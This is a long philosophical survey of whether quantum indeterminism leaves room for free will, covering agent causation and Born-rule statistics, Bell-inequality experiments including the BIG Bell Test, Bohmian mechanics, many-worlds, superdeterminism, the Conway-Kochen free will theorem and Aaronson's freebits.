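1. At the moment of choice, neither the present state of the world nor the laws of nature are up to the person choosing.
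2. Together, they fix the chance of each thing she might do.
3. So those chances are not up to her.
4. If she cannot affect the chance of an act, she does not control whether it occurs.

A defender of settling will reject step 4, because a person might settle an outcome without changing its chance. The first three steps show only that the chances are not up to her, and no argument is given for the further claim in step 4 that she cannot settle what she does. Liu avoids the conclusion by giving up the fixed odds, with a model in which free decisions may violate the Born rule in ways that experiments are unlikely to detect.

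Saka, in *Statistical Determinism*, makes the bolder claim that a statistical law can force a particular person to act a certain way. Suppose the law is that 60% of the customers in a certain cafeteria overeat on a certain day. Of the day's 100 customers, 40 have already eaten moderately, and you are next. You must overeat, because otherwise at least 41% of the customers would have eaten moderately and the law would be false.

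This follows only if the law specifies the exact share of actual customers who overeat. The Born rule instead gives a chance on each occasion. If each of 100 customers has a 0.6 chance of overeating, the total will typically be within about five of 60, and your own chance is 0.6 whatever the others did. Saka objects that chances for single events are untestable or arbitrary. But on his reading, the last atoms to decay in a radioactive sample would also have to make up for what the earlier ones did, and physicists find no sign of this.

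### Odds that change with the agent's behaviour

Runyan replies that Pereboom assumes, though nobody has shown it, that the same odds apply on many occasions and that the agent's actions cannot change them. For example, Ellie might start with a 0.32 chance of raising her hand whenever a teacher asks a question. Raising it for the first question makes her keener, so her chance rises to 0.65, then to 0.7, 0.75 and 0.87 as she keeps raising it. If she raises her hand all five times, she has departed completely from the original 32%, but her average chance over the five questions was about 0.66. The probability of the whole run was 0.32 × 0.65 × 0.7 × 0.75 × 0.87, or nearly one in ten, so the result is not very surprising.

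The psychology is plausible. Runyan cites an experiment in which people repeatedly chose whether to move their left or right hand, and each choice changed the probability of making the same choice next time. But we can still calculate an expected total when the probabilities change. Suppose that, by the end of the year, Ellie has faced 500 questions with a 0.2 probability of raising her hand and 500 with a 0.6 probability. The expected total is 100 + 300 = 400, with a standard deviation of about 14. If she settled each case freely, her changing motivation would explain why the probabilities changed, but we would still need to explain why her choices matched them and the total came out near 400.

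Runyan's point about the evidence is stronger. Nobody has calculated the odds that the Born rule gives for a person raising a hand, so nobody has observed that people's behavior matches those odds. Pereboom has to infer that it does from the success of physics elsewhere, which is reasonable but weaker evidence than a measurement.

### Agents as part of the laws

Jordan Baker, whose reply Runyan summarises, denies that the agent's choices are independent of the physical odds. On this view, it is a law of nature that whenever certain reasons and brain states produce an action, the agent helps to produce it too. The 0.32 probability that a physicist would calculate for Ellie raising her hand is then also the probability that she, as an agent, will raise it, which is why her choices match the odds.

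This removes the coincidence from her choices but seems to move it into the laws. Physicists established the Born rule with atoms and light, where no agents were among the causes. If an agent is a further cause in a brain, it is surprising that the same rule should hold there with exactly the same numbers. It is also hard to say what she contributes, because

P(hand goes up | brain state, with an agent-cause) = P(hand goes up | brain state, without one) = 0.32

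No count of raised hands could distinguish Baker's world from one without agent-causes. Physics can't refute his view, but it can't support it either.

### How improbable is the match?

Some defenders of agent causation question whether Pereboom is entitled to call the coincidence wild. His argument requires that agents who could break the odds would very probably do so at some point. But there are infinitely many possible worlds where such agents break the odds and infinitely many where they don't, and we have no reliable sense of which group is larger. We can explain the observed frequencies more simply without mentioning agents, but that doesn't show that agents don't exist.

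Pereboom doesn't need to compare all possible worlds, though. Suppose the agents' choices have nothing to do with the physical odds, so that every total from 0 to 1,000 is equally likely. The chance of a total within 30 of 320 is 61/1,001, or about 6%. The chance of similar matches in ten classes of action with unrelated odds would be less than one in a trillion. Many other assumptions about how likely each total is would give a similar answer. If we refused to make any such assumption, we would also have no reason to suspect a die that landed on six a thousand times in a row. The calculation does not count against Baker, because he denies that the choices are unrelated to the odds.

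Müller (2023), in *Taming Pereboom's Wild Coincidences*, holds that Pereboom's argument works for deterministic laws but fails for statistical ones. Under deterministic laws, agents would have to happen to choose the only permitted result every time. With a 0.32 probability of acting each time, every series of results is possible, and more than 10²⁷⁰ different series of 1,000 contain exactly 320 acts. An agent could therefore keep to the expected total and still have many choices about when to act. This shows that free choices could match the probability, but it doesn't explain why the total would stay near 320 if the agent could as easily have made it 500.

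### Laws that hold unless something interferes

Goff leaves open the possibility of free will despite the million copies. Following the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, he suggests that the laws of physics may describe only what happens when no other causes interfere. The Born rule would then give the odds that he would water Susan if nothing else interfered. If whole brains have causal powers of their own, they could change those odds without contradicting any law. He accepts that whether brains have such powers is an empirical question.

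This removes the coincidence but gives up the idea that the statistics stay the same. If the copies' brains interfere in a consistent direction, they will not produce 900,000 waterings. Saying that the Born rule does not apply to the copies, rather than that they break it, changes neither the numbers nor the threat of faster-than-light signalling.

In *Laws Loosened*, Steward (2022) doubts that every law has exceptions of this kind. A rule about a billiard ball's final position fails if someone picks up the ball or an earthquake cracks the table. But a law such as Newton's F = ma can hold without exception, because it relates force to acceleration without specifying which forces will be present. When a hand lifts the ball, the hand's force is part of F.

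Steward suggests that laws of nature limit what can happen without selecting a single course of events. Similarly, a country may require parents to register a birth within 42 days but let them pick the day. She sees no reason why every event must either be inevitable or have a precise chance set by some law. If free choices had no such chances, there would be no odds that agents' choices had to match.

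Steward's comparison is more helpful for Newton's law than for the Born rule. A registration law analogous to the Born rule would set the 42-day limit and also give the probability of registration on each day. She needs some events in the brain to fall outside the rule, and nothing in quantum theory indicates that any do.

### A secret list

Suppose a woman makes a private list for the next thousand days, marking 320 of them "walk", in no discernible order, and the rest "home". Every morning a quantum event in her brain, with a 0.32 chance of resulting in a walk, determines what she does, and the result always matches her list.

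A statistician who sees only the results will find nothing odd. She walks on 32% of the days. Walks are about as common after a walk as after a day at home, and she walks two days running about 0.32² × 999 ≈ 102 times. Further tests for randomness give ordinary results too, because chance could easily have produced a record like this. Yet anyone who has the list can predict every result:

P(walk | the list has "walk") = 1

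P(walk | the list has "home") = 0

P(walk) = 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 0 = 0.32

Without the list, the best anyone can do is guess "home" every day and be right 68% of the time.

Tests on the results alone can therefore detect a wrong total or a pattern, but not agreement with something outside the record, such as an agent's intentions. Detecting that agreement requires comparing the results with the intentions, as researchers do in experiments where people try to influence random numbers.

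The list also shows how hard it is to leave all the statistics unchanged. Suppose she wrote it on paper and locked it in a drawer, where it could not influence her brain. According to the Born rule, the chance of a walk is then 0.32 whatever the paper lists for that day. We should therefore expect the paper and the results to agree on 320 × 0.32 + 680 × 0.68, or about 565, of the days. Instead, they agree on all 1,000. The results look normal on their own, but together with the paper they violate the rule by a wide margin.

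The proposal does no better if she keeps the list in her memory and that memory influences the event. Her memory is part of her brain's physical state, so the odds calculated from that state would be 1 or 0 each morning instead of 0.32, and she would be carrying out a plan in the ordinary way.

So all the statistics can stay the same only if no separate physical record of her choice exists beforehand. A defender could say that she makes up her mind in the quantum event itself, but then the intentions she formed the night before influence her walk only through their effect on the odds.

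Alice could also signal to Bob while keeping her totals normal. Suppose she could pick each of her results, and the two had agreed on a random sequence of ups and downs. She could follow the sequence to send "yes" and reverse it to send "no". Her results would look random to anyone who didn't know the sequence, but Bob always gets the opposite result, so he could read the message at once.

### Compressing the record

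*CTMU insight*, a post on the forum LessWrong, frames the question as whether the record of quantum outcomes can be compressed. (The CTMU is Chris Langan's theory of reality.) We can write the record as a string of n zeros and ones. Its Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. If the results are random with even odds, this length is nearly always close to n, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand can be printed by a program more than ten digits shorter than the string. The digits of π look random, but a short program can print as many of them as we like. If quantum outcomes were like that, the Born rule's odds would reflect our ignorance of the program.

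The post gives the example of a simulation whose makers care how history turns out. Suppose we live in one, and the Born rule gives a 99% chance of a catastrophe that prevents humanity from ever building a superintelligence and a 1% chance that humanity builds one. If the simulators wanted only histories with a superintelligence, we should expect the 1% outcome. They might fill in details as a novelist does, and our desires might influence those details as a character's desires influence a plot. The author does not claim that any of this is so and would bet against minds affecting quantum outcomes, but points out that the usual case against it assumes the outcomes are truly random.

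In the comments, critics objected that an initial test of anyone who claims to influence quantum outcomes would cost a few hundred dollars. The author did not expect an effect that obvious, and argued only that the effect might not be exactly zero. Critics also doubted that steering history would make the record more compressible. Even a very long chess game has a short description if a simple pseudorandom program chooses the legal moves, but the description is much longer if strong chess programs play to win, because it has to include those programs. The author conceded that it was unclear whether steering would shorten the record, and accepted that a short program for a trillion quantum coin flips would not by itself show that minds affect them, because the program would also have to involve the decisions of conscious beings.

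The secret list is another reason to doubt the test. A thousand results with a probability of 0.32 usually take about 904 binary digits to describe, even if the woman settled every one according to an irregular list. So we can't tell whether an agent settled the results by checking whether the record can be compressed. The digits of π can be compressed, though no agent had any influence on them. There is also no general method for finding the shortest program that produces a record, so failing to compress a record never proves that it is random.

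### A limit on better predictions

The physicists Roger Colbeck and Renato Renner asked whether anything like the secret list could exist. As a toy example, Colbeck and Renner (2012), in *The completeness of quantum theory for predicting measurement outcomes*, add a parameter Z to the quantum state. Knowing Z improves predictions, but if all its values are equally likely, anyone who doesn't know it will find the usual quantum odds. Colbeck and Renner (2010), in *No extension of quantum theory can have improved predictive power*, prove that no such parameter is possible under two assumptions. For a system whose quantum state is as complete as the theory allows,

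P(result | state, measurement, extra information) = P(result | state, measurement)

They assume that quantum theory predicts the correct statistics and that it correctly treats microscopic processes, at least briefly, as smooth evolution of the system and its surroundings. They also assume that experimenters can choose measurements freely, meaning that a choice can be uncorrelated with everything that a signal from it could not reach at or below the speed of light.

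Alice's and Bob's photons can illustrate the main part of the proof, which concerns entangled pairs. With filters at angles α and β, their results agree with probability cos²(β − α). Suppose Alice chooses among 0°, 18°, 36°, 54° and 72°, and Bob among 9°, 27°, 45°, 63° and 81°. Suppose also that someone has information that changes the chance of Alice's photon passing at 0° from ½ to p.

At angles 9° apart, the two results differ with a probability of only sin² 9°, or about 0.024. Given the information, Bob's chance at 9° must therefore be close to p, Alice's at 18° must be close to Bob's at 9°, and so on, for nine steps in all, up to Bob's at 81°. But Alice's result at 0° and Bob's at 81° agree with a probability of only about 0.024, so Bob's chance at 81° must also be close to 1 − p.

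So p and 1 − p can differ by at most the sum of ten of these small probabilities, or about 0.245. This keeps p within about 0.12 of ½, on average over the possible values of the information. With steps of 1° instead of 9°, p stays within about 0.014 of ½ on average, and this limit approaches zero as the steps get smaller, which makes the information useless. Colbeck and Renner extend the result to other measurements and states.

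*About possible extensions of quantum theory* (Ghirardi and Romano 2013) accepts that the proof is formally correct but denies that it is as general as Colbeck and Renner claim. The problem is the assumption of free choice, which, as *Completely real?* (2020) explains, combines two more familiar assumptions. Measurement independence says that the settings are uncorrelated with the hidden facts. The other assumption says that, given those facts, Alice's odds do not depend on Bob's setting. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (Del Santo and Gisin 2026) lists locality and freedom of choice as separate assumptions of Bell's theorem, an earlier result about hidden variables, which makes it easier to see that someone could reject locality and keep freedom.

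In Bohmian mechanics, Alice's setting can influence Bob's result, but experimenters choose their settings as freely as in any other theory. Colbeck and Renner conclude that the theory violates their assumption of free choice. Ghirardi and Romano reply that this gives no reason to think experimenters in a Bohmian world lack freedom, and their reply seems right.

*Observability and Predictability in Quantum and Post-Quantum Physics* (2024) adds that the theorem does not distinguish information that someone could use to make a prediction from facts that nobody could ever use that way. The particle positions in Bohmian mechanics specify every future result, but nobody can use them to learn the results in advance.

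If the theorem's assumptions hold, knowing what the woman intended the night before cannot help anyone predict her walk better than the full quantum state does. Either her intention is part of that state and influences her as any physical cause would, or it gives no further information about what she will do. The theorem does not rule out her settling the outcome at the moment of choice, since it applies only to information that someone could consult at any time. If Bohmian mechanics is true instead, there is hidden information about what she will do, but it consists of the positions of particles, which she did not choose.

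## Whether quantum outcomes are really undetermined

An agent can settle an outcome only if the past has not already fixed it. Most proposals that give a mind some part in quantum events assume that nothing fixes the results beforehand, but physics has not established this. The best evidence for this assumption comes from experiments on entangled particles, which rule out one large family of hidden causes. Several deterministic theories are still consistent with these experiments, and they differ on what a person's choice does.

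### Bell's inequality

In 1964 the physicist John Bell proved that local hidden causes cannot produce all the results that quantum theory predicts. "Local" means that what a photon does depends on the photon and its surroundings, not on what someone far away is doing at that moment.

Suppose Alice sets her filter at 0° or 45°, and Bob sets his at 22.5° or −22.5°. Their photons are in the entangled state described earlier, so their results agree with probability cos²(β − α). Score a photon +1 if it passes and −1 if the filter absorbs it, and multiply the two scores for each pair. The product is +1 when the results agree and −1 when they differ. Write E(α, β) for its average over many pairs, and combine the four averages like this:

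S = E(0°, 22.5°) + E(0°, −22.5°) + E(45°, 22.5°) − E(45°, −22.5°)

Now suppose hidden facts fix in advance what each photon would do at either of its angles, whatever the distant filter is doing. Call the scores of Alice's photon A (at 0°) and A′ (at 45°), and those of Bob's photon B and B′. For each pair, the sum is

AB + AB′ + A′B − A′B′ = A(B + B′) + A′(B − B′)

If B and B′ are equal, the second bracket is zero, and if they are opposite, the first bracket is zero. In both cases the total is 2 or −2. S is an average of these totals, so it is at most 2.

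Quantum theory predicts a larger S, about 2.83. The results agree about 85% of the time in the first three combinations, where the angles differ by 22.5°, and about 15% of the time in the last, where they differ by 67.5°, so each of the four terms contributes about 0.707.

The proof does not assume determinism. Local hidden causes that give each result only a probability obey the same limit, because one can treat the remaining randomness as a further hidden fact. A value above 2 therefore doesn't show that the results are random. It shows that at least one of these assumptions is false:

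- Locality: neither result depends on the distant setting or the distant result, once the hidden facts are given.
- Measurement independence: the choice of settings is uncorrelated with the hidden facts, so the pairs measured at each combination of angles are a fair sample.
- Single results: each measurement has one result and not several.
- No backward causation: the settings do not influence the photons' earlier state.

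Violations of Bell's inequality still imply a kind of randomness. If signals faster than light are impossible and the settings are independent, nobody can predict all the results. Suppose someone could predict both results in every run, for whatever settings Alice and Bob chose. If S is above 2, at least one of these predictions must depend on the distant setting. That person could then work out the distant setting from a nearby result, which would be a signal faster than light. This argument limits only what anyone can predict, so hidden facts that nobody can ever learn might still fix the results.

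### Testing the limit

*Proposal to use Humans to switch settings in a Bell experiment* (Hardy, 2017) describes how experimenters closed the gaps one by one. In 1972 Stuart Freedman and John Clauser found a violation of a Bell inequality by six standard deviations. Ten years later, Alain Aspect and colleagues switched the settings while the photons were in flight, so that no signal about a setting could reach the other side in time. But their switching was periodic, and each setting happened to have returned to its original value by the time a signal could have crossed. In 1998 an Innsbruck team used random-number generators to choose the settings, with the two sides 400 metres apart. A 2010 experiment in the Canary Islands spanned 144 kilometres.

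Detectors also miss many photons, and the ones they catch might be unrepresentative. By 2015 three experiments had dealt with this problem and the timing problem together. But they still relied on physical devices to choose the settings, and a hidden cause in the distant past might have influenced both the devices and the photons.

*Challenging local realism with human choices* (Abellán, Acín and colleagues, 2018) describes the BIG Bell Test, in which about 100,000 volunteers played an online game, typing zeros and ones while a program tried to guess the next digit. The project collected more than 97 million digits. On 30 November 2016, it sent them to laboratories on five continents, which used them to choose their instrument settings in 13 experiments.

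People are poor at producing random sequences. The volunteers typed zero 52% of the time and switched digits 64% of the time, whereas both figures would average 50% in a random sequence. These patterns don't by themselves invalidate the test, because the proof requires only that the settings be uncorrelated with the hidden facts about the particles.

Most of the experiments clearly exceeded their limits, with results of up to 2.79 where the limit was 2. In Vienna, settings chosen by people gave 2.639 and settings from a quantum random-number generator gave 2.643, with uncertainties of less than 0.01. A similar comparison in Munich also found no significant difference.

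Abellán and colleagues conclude that if human will is free and nothing travels faster than light, some physical events are intrinsically random. Their experiment provides no evidence that human will is free. Its timing was also a weakness, because the volunteers' digits took seconds to reach the instruments. Light can cross the Earth in 43 milliseconds, so each choice could in principle have influenced both sides of an experiment. *Analysis of assumptions in BIG Bell Test experiments* (2019) makes this criticism and adds that most of the tests needed further assumptions. But the volunteers' choices reached many differently built experiments at once, so a hidden influence would have had to produce the right result in all of them.

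### Hardy's test for minds

Hardy proposes a stricter experiment to look for something the BIG Bell Test could not have found. About 100 people at each end of a 100-kilometre setup would wear headsets that record their brains' electrical activity, which would switch the settings directly. Light takes a third of a millisecond to cover that distance, so pressing a button would be far too slow. With many people at each end, some switches at both ends would happen too late for any signal to reach the other end before the measurement there.

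The idea behind it combines determinism with dualism. If the physical world is local and deterministic, information about each setting device's earlier state could reach the other end in time to predict the device's next setting, and the photon there could respond to that prediction. Such a local theory can reproduce quantum theory's correlations as long as the predictions are right. But if a mind outside physics changes a setting at the last moment, the prediction is wrong. On this view, S should fall to 2 or below when people choose the settings and stay near 2.83 when machines do.

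In Hardy's simple model, each photon still has an even chance of either result whatever anyone chooses. Only the correlations between photons would change, so people could not use the effect to control a photon or send signals. Proposals that let a mind bias its own results do not rule out signalling.

Hardy (2015), in *Bell inequalities with retarded settings*, more or less fully expects quantum theory to hold even when people do the switching. In the 2017 proposal, he gives the opposite outcome a probability of 1–2% "on my more optimistic days". The close match between people and machines in Vienna fits Hardy's expectation but doesn't test the hypothesis, because information about the volunteers' choices had ample time to reach both sides.

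### Hidden positions

Louis de Broglie first suggested in 1927 that a wave guides particles along definite paths, and David Bohm revived the idea in 1952. In Bohmian mechanics, the quantum state and the starting positions of all the particles determine every outcome. The theory is nonlocal, so it can violate Bell's inequality.

In this theory, an experimenter's choice can affect the result of a spin measurement. A magnet sends each particle up or down, and the exit it takes counts as its result. If the odds are even, the particles that start in the upper half of the beam go up and the rest go down. If the experimenter turns the magnet upside down, each particle still takes the same exit, but that exit now stands for the opposite result.

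She can't exploit this, because she can't find out which half of the beam the next particle is in without disturbing it. The odds stay 50/50 whichever way the magnet points.

Her decision to turn the magnet has hidden causes too, because her brain consists of particles whose positions, together with the quantum state, fix what she decides. Her reasons can still explain the decision in the ordinary way, as compatibilists hold. But no result is left undetermined for her to settle, and the Born rule's probabilities reflect ignorance of the particles' positions.

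Bohmian mechanics is hard to reconcile with relativity. If Alice's setting affects Bob's result instantly, one of their measurements must have come first, but in relativity there is no fact about which one did. Physicists also argued in mid-2025 that the speed of particles tunneling through a barrier did not fit the theory's predictions. A real conflict would be surprising, because Bohmian mechanics gives the same statistics as standard quantum theory if the particles' starting positions follow the Born rule.

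### Every result at once

In the many-worlds interpretation, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, a measurement has more than one result, so Bell's conclusion does not follow. When a photon meets a filter at 60°, it passes on one branch and the filter absorbs it on another. The weights of these branches are their squared amplitudes, 0.25 and 0.75.

An agent can change these weights. If the experimenter turns her filter from 60° to 30°, the weight of the branch where the photon passes rises from 0.25 to 0.75. But she cannot make one result occur instead of the other, because both occur. This theory therefore contains no event in which an agent makes one future real and excludes the rest, which is what some libertarians want.

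Deciding still matters even though every decision happens on some branch, because the branches don't have equal weights. A doctor with clear reasons to prescribe drug A does so on branches with nearly all the weight. A careless doctor gives the wrong drug on branches with much more total weight than a careful doctor does. Deliberation affects the weights through ordinary causes in the brain. It is still contested why weights should guide a choice as probabilities do, given that nothing happens by chance.

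Peter van Inwagen's replays also look different under the many-worlds interpretation. If a quantum event in Alice's brain leaves open whether she lies, then one later Alice lies and another tells the truth, and both have exactly the same past up to that event. Nothing explains why one of them is the liar, but both outcomes are real, so neither happened instead of the other.

### A correlation between choice and photon

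Superdeterminism keeps locality and single results but gives up measurement independence. To reach a high S, the results must agree at three combinations of angles and differ at the fourth. No set of fixed answers can meet all four conditions, and the best sets fail exactly one. If the settings are independent of these hidden answers and all four combinations are equally common, the failing combination comes up a quarter of the time, so the photons succeed at most 75% of the time. Quantum theory predicts 85%. A local deterministic theory can match this if the settings are correlated with the hidden answers so that the failing combination comes up only about 15% of the time.

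In the BIG Bell Test, then, either the volunteers would have had to avoid the combinations of settings at which the photons would fail to match quantum predictions, or the sources would have had to send photons suited to what the volunteers were about to type. *Experimental test of measurement dependent local Bell inequality with human free will* (2018) uses one team's data to estimate how far hidden variables would have to constrain people's choices.

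Hossenfelder (2020), in *Superdeterminism*, thinks this description is misleading. She concludes from the measurement problem that a deeper theory must underlie quantum mechanics and that quantum probabilities reflect missing information. In her view, superdeterminism is the only known consistent way for such a theory to be local and deterministic and still produce the observed correlations.

In her picture, a particle evolves towards one of the results that the detector allows, and the detector's setting helps determine where it ends up. Only the setting at the time of measurement matters. She argues that people see a conspiracy because they trace that setting back through the experimenter's brain to an earlier state of the world, which makes it look as if something arranged the experimenter's decision to suit the particle. A correlation between the setting and the hidden variables does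 not mean that the hidden variables caused the setting. Experimenters can choose settings just as they do in ordinary quantum mechanics.

This works well for one particle and one detector, where it would be no surprise if the setting affected the result. It is less convincing for two distant detectors. If Alice chooses her angle at the last moment, no signal travelling at or below the speed of light can reach Bob's photon before it is measured. The photon must still behave as if it came from a sample suited to her choice. Hossenfelder answers that subtle connections between all things may simply be how nature is. That hypothesis is coherent, but it doesn't explain the match between Alice's choice and Bob's photon.

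Accounts of the theory also disagree about how the hidden facts affect the experimenter. *The burden of Fundamentality* (2026) describes them as determining or constraining the experimenter's settings. On that description, choosing a setting is a Newcomb problem like the one with the two boxes.

### Is anyone less free?

Hossenfelder holds that superdeterminism raises no questions about free will beyond those ordinary determinism raises. *A Heptalemma for Quantum Mechanics* (2025) also calls it debatable whether losing measurement independence means losing free will. It notes that some theories drop measurement independence without being deterministic, and that one approach relaxes it while still treating the measurement settings as inputs from outside.

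Waegell and McQueen (2025), in *From statistical dependence to the space of possible superdeterministic theories*, disagree. They define superdeterminism as the claim that random sampling systematically fails to give representative samples. They contrast this with a 1936 poll by the magazine *Literary Digest*, which surveyed 2.4 million Americans and wrongly predicted that Franklin Roosevelt would lose. The sample was mostly wealthy people, and a better method would have fixed the error. If superdeterminism is true, samples come out biased even when people do everything right, so no method would help.

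They argue that this conflicts with some prominent compatibilist accounts of free will. That is plausible, because compatibilists often care about what people can do if they want to, and an experimenter who wanted to pick settings unrelated to her photons would always fail. Still, the loss is narrow, since she could act on her reasons in everything else.

Waegell (2026) argues in *On measurement, superdeterminism, free will, and contextuality* that the freedom or independence of measurement settings ultimately means getting representative samples, whether agents choose the settings freely or at random. This seems right, and it explains why a random-number generator can serve as well as a person in these experiments. Bell's theorem requires the settings to be unrelated to the particles, which is a much weaker condition than free will.

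### The charge against superdeterminism

Experiments throughout science rely on random samples. If researchers randomly expose half of a group of mice to smoke and those mice get more cancer than the rest, someone could always reply that the mice exposed happened to be the ones that were going to get cancer anyway. *Bell's Theorem, Quantum Probabilities, and Superdeterminism* (2020) quotes the physicists Abner Shimony, Michael Horne and John Clauser, who objected in 1976 that "skepticism of this sort will essentially dismiss all results of scientific experimentation".

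Someone who rejects measurement independence can consistently say that it fails for photons and electrons but holds, for all practical purposes, for mice. But the violation has to link the particles to whatever chooses the measurement settings, and experimenters have used algorithms, starlight and input from 100,000 volunteers. A theory in which all of these are correlated with photons, but a coin toss is never correlated with the health of a mouse, needs to explain the difference.

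Waegell and McQueen find a conspiratorial element in every version of superdeterminism but call the idea "pre-scientific" rather than unscientific. Superdeterminism does not require complicated starting conditions. In one existing model, every point of space has its own copy of a whole Bohmian universe, and all the copies start in the same state. But the model keeps its starting conditions simple only by adding an extravagant number of universes.

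Abellán and colleagues say that no experiment can test superdeterminism, whereas Hossenfelder expects a superdeterministic theory to depart from quantum predictions when the hidden variables are not effectively random. Both can be right, because the general claim that everything was arranged in advance fits any data, but a specific theory with definite laws could fail a test.

### The free will theorem

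The mathematicians John Conway and Simon Kochen approached the question from the experimenter's side. Their theorem concerns "spin 1" particles, for which a measurement of squared spin along any direction gives 0 or 1. Conway and Kochen (2008), in *The Strong Free Will Theorem*, use three premises:

- SPIN: measuring squared spin along three perpendicular directions always gives two 1s and one 0, in some order.
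- TWIN: two suitably entangled particles give the same answer when Alice and Bob measure them along the same direction.
- MIN: when the measurements are too far apart for light to connect them, Bob can freely choose any of 33 particular directions without affecting the response of Alice's particle, and Alice can freely choose any of 40 perpendicular triples without affecting the response of Bob's.

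A choice is free here if the past does not determine it. According to the theorem, if the premises hold, the particle's response to a triple measurement is not determined by anything earlier in the universe either, whichever observer's time order one uses.

The proof assumes that the past does fix the responses and derives a contradiction. MIN implies that Bob's particle has a definite answer for each of the 33 directions, whatever Alice does. TWIN implies that Alice's particle must give the same answers. SPIN implies that the answers for every perpendicular triple among these directions must be two 1s and one 0. But the triples share so many directions that no assignment of 0s and 1s can satisfy them all. Kochen and Ernst Specker first proved a result of this kind in 1967, using a larger set of directions.

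Conway and Kochen sum up the result by saying that if people have free will, particles have "their own small share of this valuable commodity". They suggest that the freedom of particles ultimately explains ours, though they admit nobody yet understands the connection.

The theorem cannot provide that explanation, because it assumes that the experimenters are free. A determinist can deny this premise, and a compatibilist can say that free choices may be functions of the past, in which case the theorem is not about free will as compatibilists understand it. The premise may not be necessary either. *Systems of random variables and the Free Will Theorem* (2020) argues that it only rules out a conspiracy of nature that would mislead experimenters about the statistics, and *On the Free Will Theorem* (2022) offers a proof that does not use choice or free will. Conway and Kochen themselves allow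 a computer program to replace the experimenters, if we assume that the particles have no access to the program.

The particles' freedom is equally weak. Conway and Kochen deny that it is mere randomness, arguing that one could write down any random numbers in advance and so turn a random theory into a deterministic one, which the theorem refutes. Goldstein, Tausk and colleagues (2009), in *What Does the Free Will Theorem Actually Prove?*, find a mistake in this step. The odds for the pair depend on both choices, so each of the 40 × 33 = 1,320 combinations would need a separate list of random results. The list each particle uses would then depend on the distant choice, which MIN forbids. Quantum theory's probabilities satisfy all three premises, since Bob's particle gives a result of 1 in two-thirds of trials whatever Alice does.

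The objection succeeds. The theorem excludes deterministic theories that satisfy its premises, as earlier results had already done, and does not affect ordinary quantum chance. *Indeterminism and Undecidability* (2020) puts it in the same form as Bell's theorem, which says that determinism, quantum mechanics, a locality condition and free choice (meaning independent settings) cannot all hold. Bohmian mechanics rejects the locality condition, and superdeterminism rejects free choice.

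### Unpredictable without being random

Events are usually treated as either fixed by the past or random with known odds. Aaronson's *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* explores a third possibility, which economists call Knightian uncertainty, in which nobody could ever find the right odds. The chance that a radium atom decays in the next hour is a well-defined number, and Aaronson agrees with critics that this kind of randomness has nothing to do with freedom. Aaronson calls a system "free" if no outside observer, using any technology that physics allows, could calculate even the probabilities of what it will do without destroying it.

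This uncertainty would come from "freebits". A qubit is a quantum system with two distinguishable states, like the spin of an electron. A freebit is a qubit whose state nobody could know, even as a set of probabilities, because it has survived undisturbed since the beginning of the universe. It has to be a quantum system because a predictor could read an ordinary hidden bit without changing it. Measuring a qubit generally disturbs it, and by the no-cloning theorem, no process can copy an unknown quantum state.

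Most qubits would not qualify as freebits, because a freebit must have no large-scale object in its history that a predictor could examine. Suppose photons arrive from a laser in the next room with a slight, slowly changing bias in their polarisation. A predictor could work out the odds by examining the laser, even if something mysterious had once affected it. Light left over from the early universe is a candidate, since it still reaches the Earth and interacts with matter. But it set out some 380,000 years after the Big Bang, so its qubits would have had to survive the hot gas before that. It also seems absurd that someone deep in a mine, shielded from this light, would lose her freedom.

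If freebits reached a brain and the brain amplified their effects, they could change a decision. Aaronson adopts Carl Hoefer's idea that the explanation might then run backwards in time. The basic equations of physics work equally well in both directions of time, so one could say that a photon had a certain state long ago because of what someone decided today. To prevent paradoxes, Aaronson allows such explanations only for microscopic facts that left no record anywhere, and a fact explained this way must not cause anything else.

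Aaronson remains sceptical of the picture but insists that it could turn out to be false. It would fail if

- scientists could predict people as accurately as they predict comets, or as reliably as they give the odds for radioactive atoms;
- cosmologists found that the early universe had a simple, fully describable quantum state;
- every qubit that affects a brain had a large-scale object in its history from which a predictor could work out its state;
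- amplification in the brain took far too long (ten seconds would be acceptable, a year would not), or left other traces that a predictor could read without touching the brain.

It also seems to conflict with a version of Wigner's friend in which someone puts a thinking agent into a superposition and then checks for interference. The same freebits would have to explain different decisions on different branches, so Aaronson accepts that it must be impossible to do this experiment on a free agent.

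### Is unpredictability influence?

Many people object to Aaronson that unpredictability has nothing to do with free will. Aaronson concedes that the two are different but treats unpredictability as necessary for free will, much as intelligent behaviour might be necessary for consciousness without being sufficient. He hopes that studying unpredictability, which science can measure, will lead to progress on the rest of the problem.

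Aaronson's gerbil example shows how much his sense of freedom leaves out. In it, a deterministic program converses as well as a person and breaks ties between options using the movements of a gerbil in a box across the room. If those movements depend on freebits, the program and gerbil together are free in Aaronson's sense, and the program stops being free when someone disconnects the gerbil. Yet the gerbil knows nothing about the conversation and contributes nothing to the program's reasons.

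Aaronson replies that the gerbil is easy to swap for another source of randomness, whereas in a brain the unpredictable part may be inseparable from the part that thinks. If so, no one could copy a person's mind without losing something, which would matter a great deal for whether a copy of me is me. It is harder to see how this would give me more control, because noise doesn't come to depend on my reasons just because no one can remove it.

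Freebits also don't help with van Inwagen's replays. Lara Buchak replied to van Inwagen that free acts might have no probabilities, and freebits may look like a physical basis for this. But the uncertainty about freebits concerns what anyone inside the universe could know. If God returned the universe to exactly its earlier state, the freebits would return to their earlier states too. The Born rule would then give definite odds for each replay, and the share of lies should settle as before.

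Only the backward explanations give the agent something like influence over the freebits, and they depend on our being free to choose which of two connected events explains the other. If the equations are neutral, as Aaronson says, then the physics gives no reason to say that my decision explains the ancient photon rather than the reverse.

### What physicists believe

In 2025 the journal *Nature* emailed more than 15,000 researchers who had published on quantum mechanics and received over 1,100 replies, as reported in Scientific American's *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*. It was the largest survey of its kind. When asked for the best interpretation, they answered as follows:

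| Interpretation | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Copenhagen (the standard textbook view) | 36% |
| Knowledge-based readings | 17% |
| Many-worlds | 15% |
| Bohmian mechanics | 7% |
| Spontaneous collapse | 4% |
| Relational quantum mechanics | 4% |

About a fifth therefore preferred one of the two deterministic theories on the list. Only 24% thought their favoured interpretation was correct. Support for Copenhagen was lower, at 20%, among those who had worked on the foundations or philosophy of the subject.

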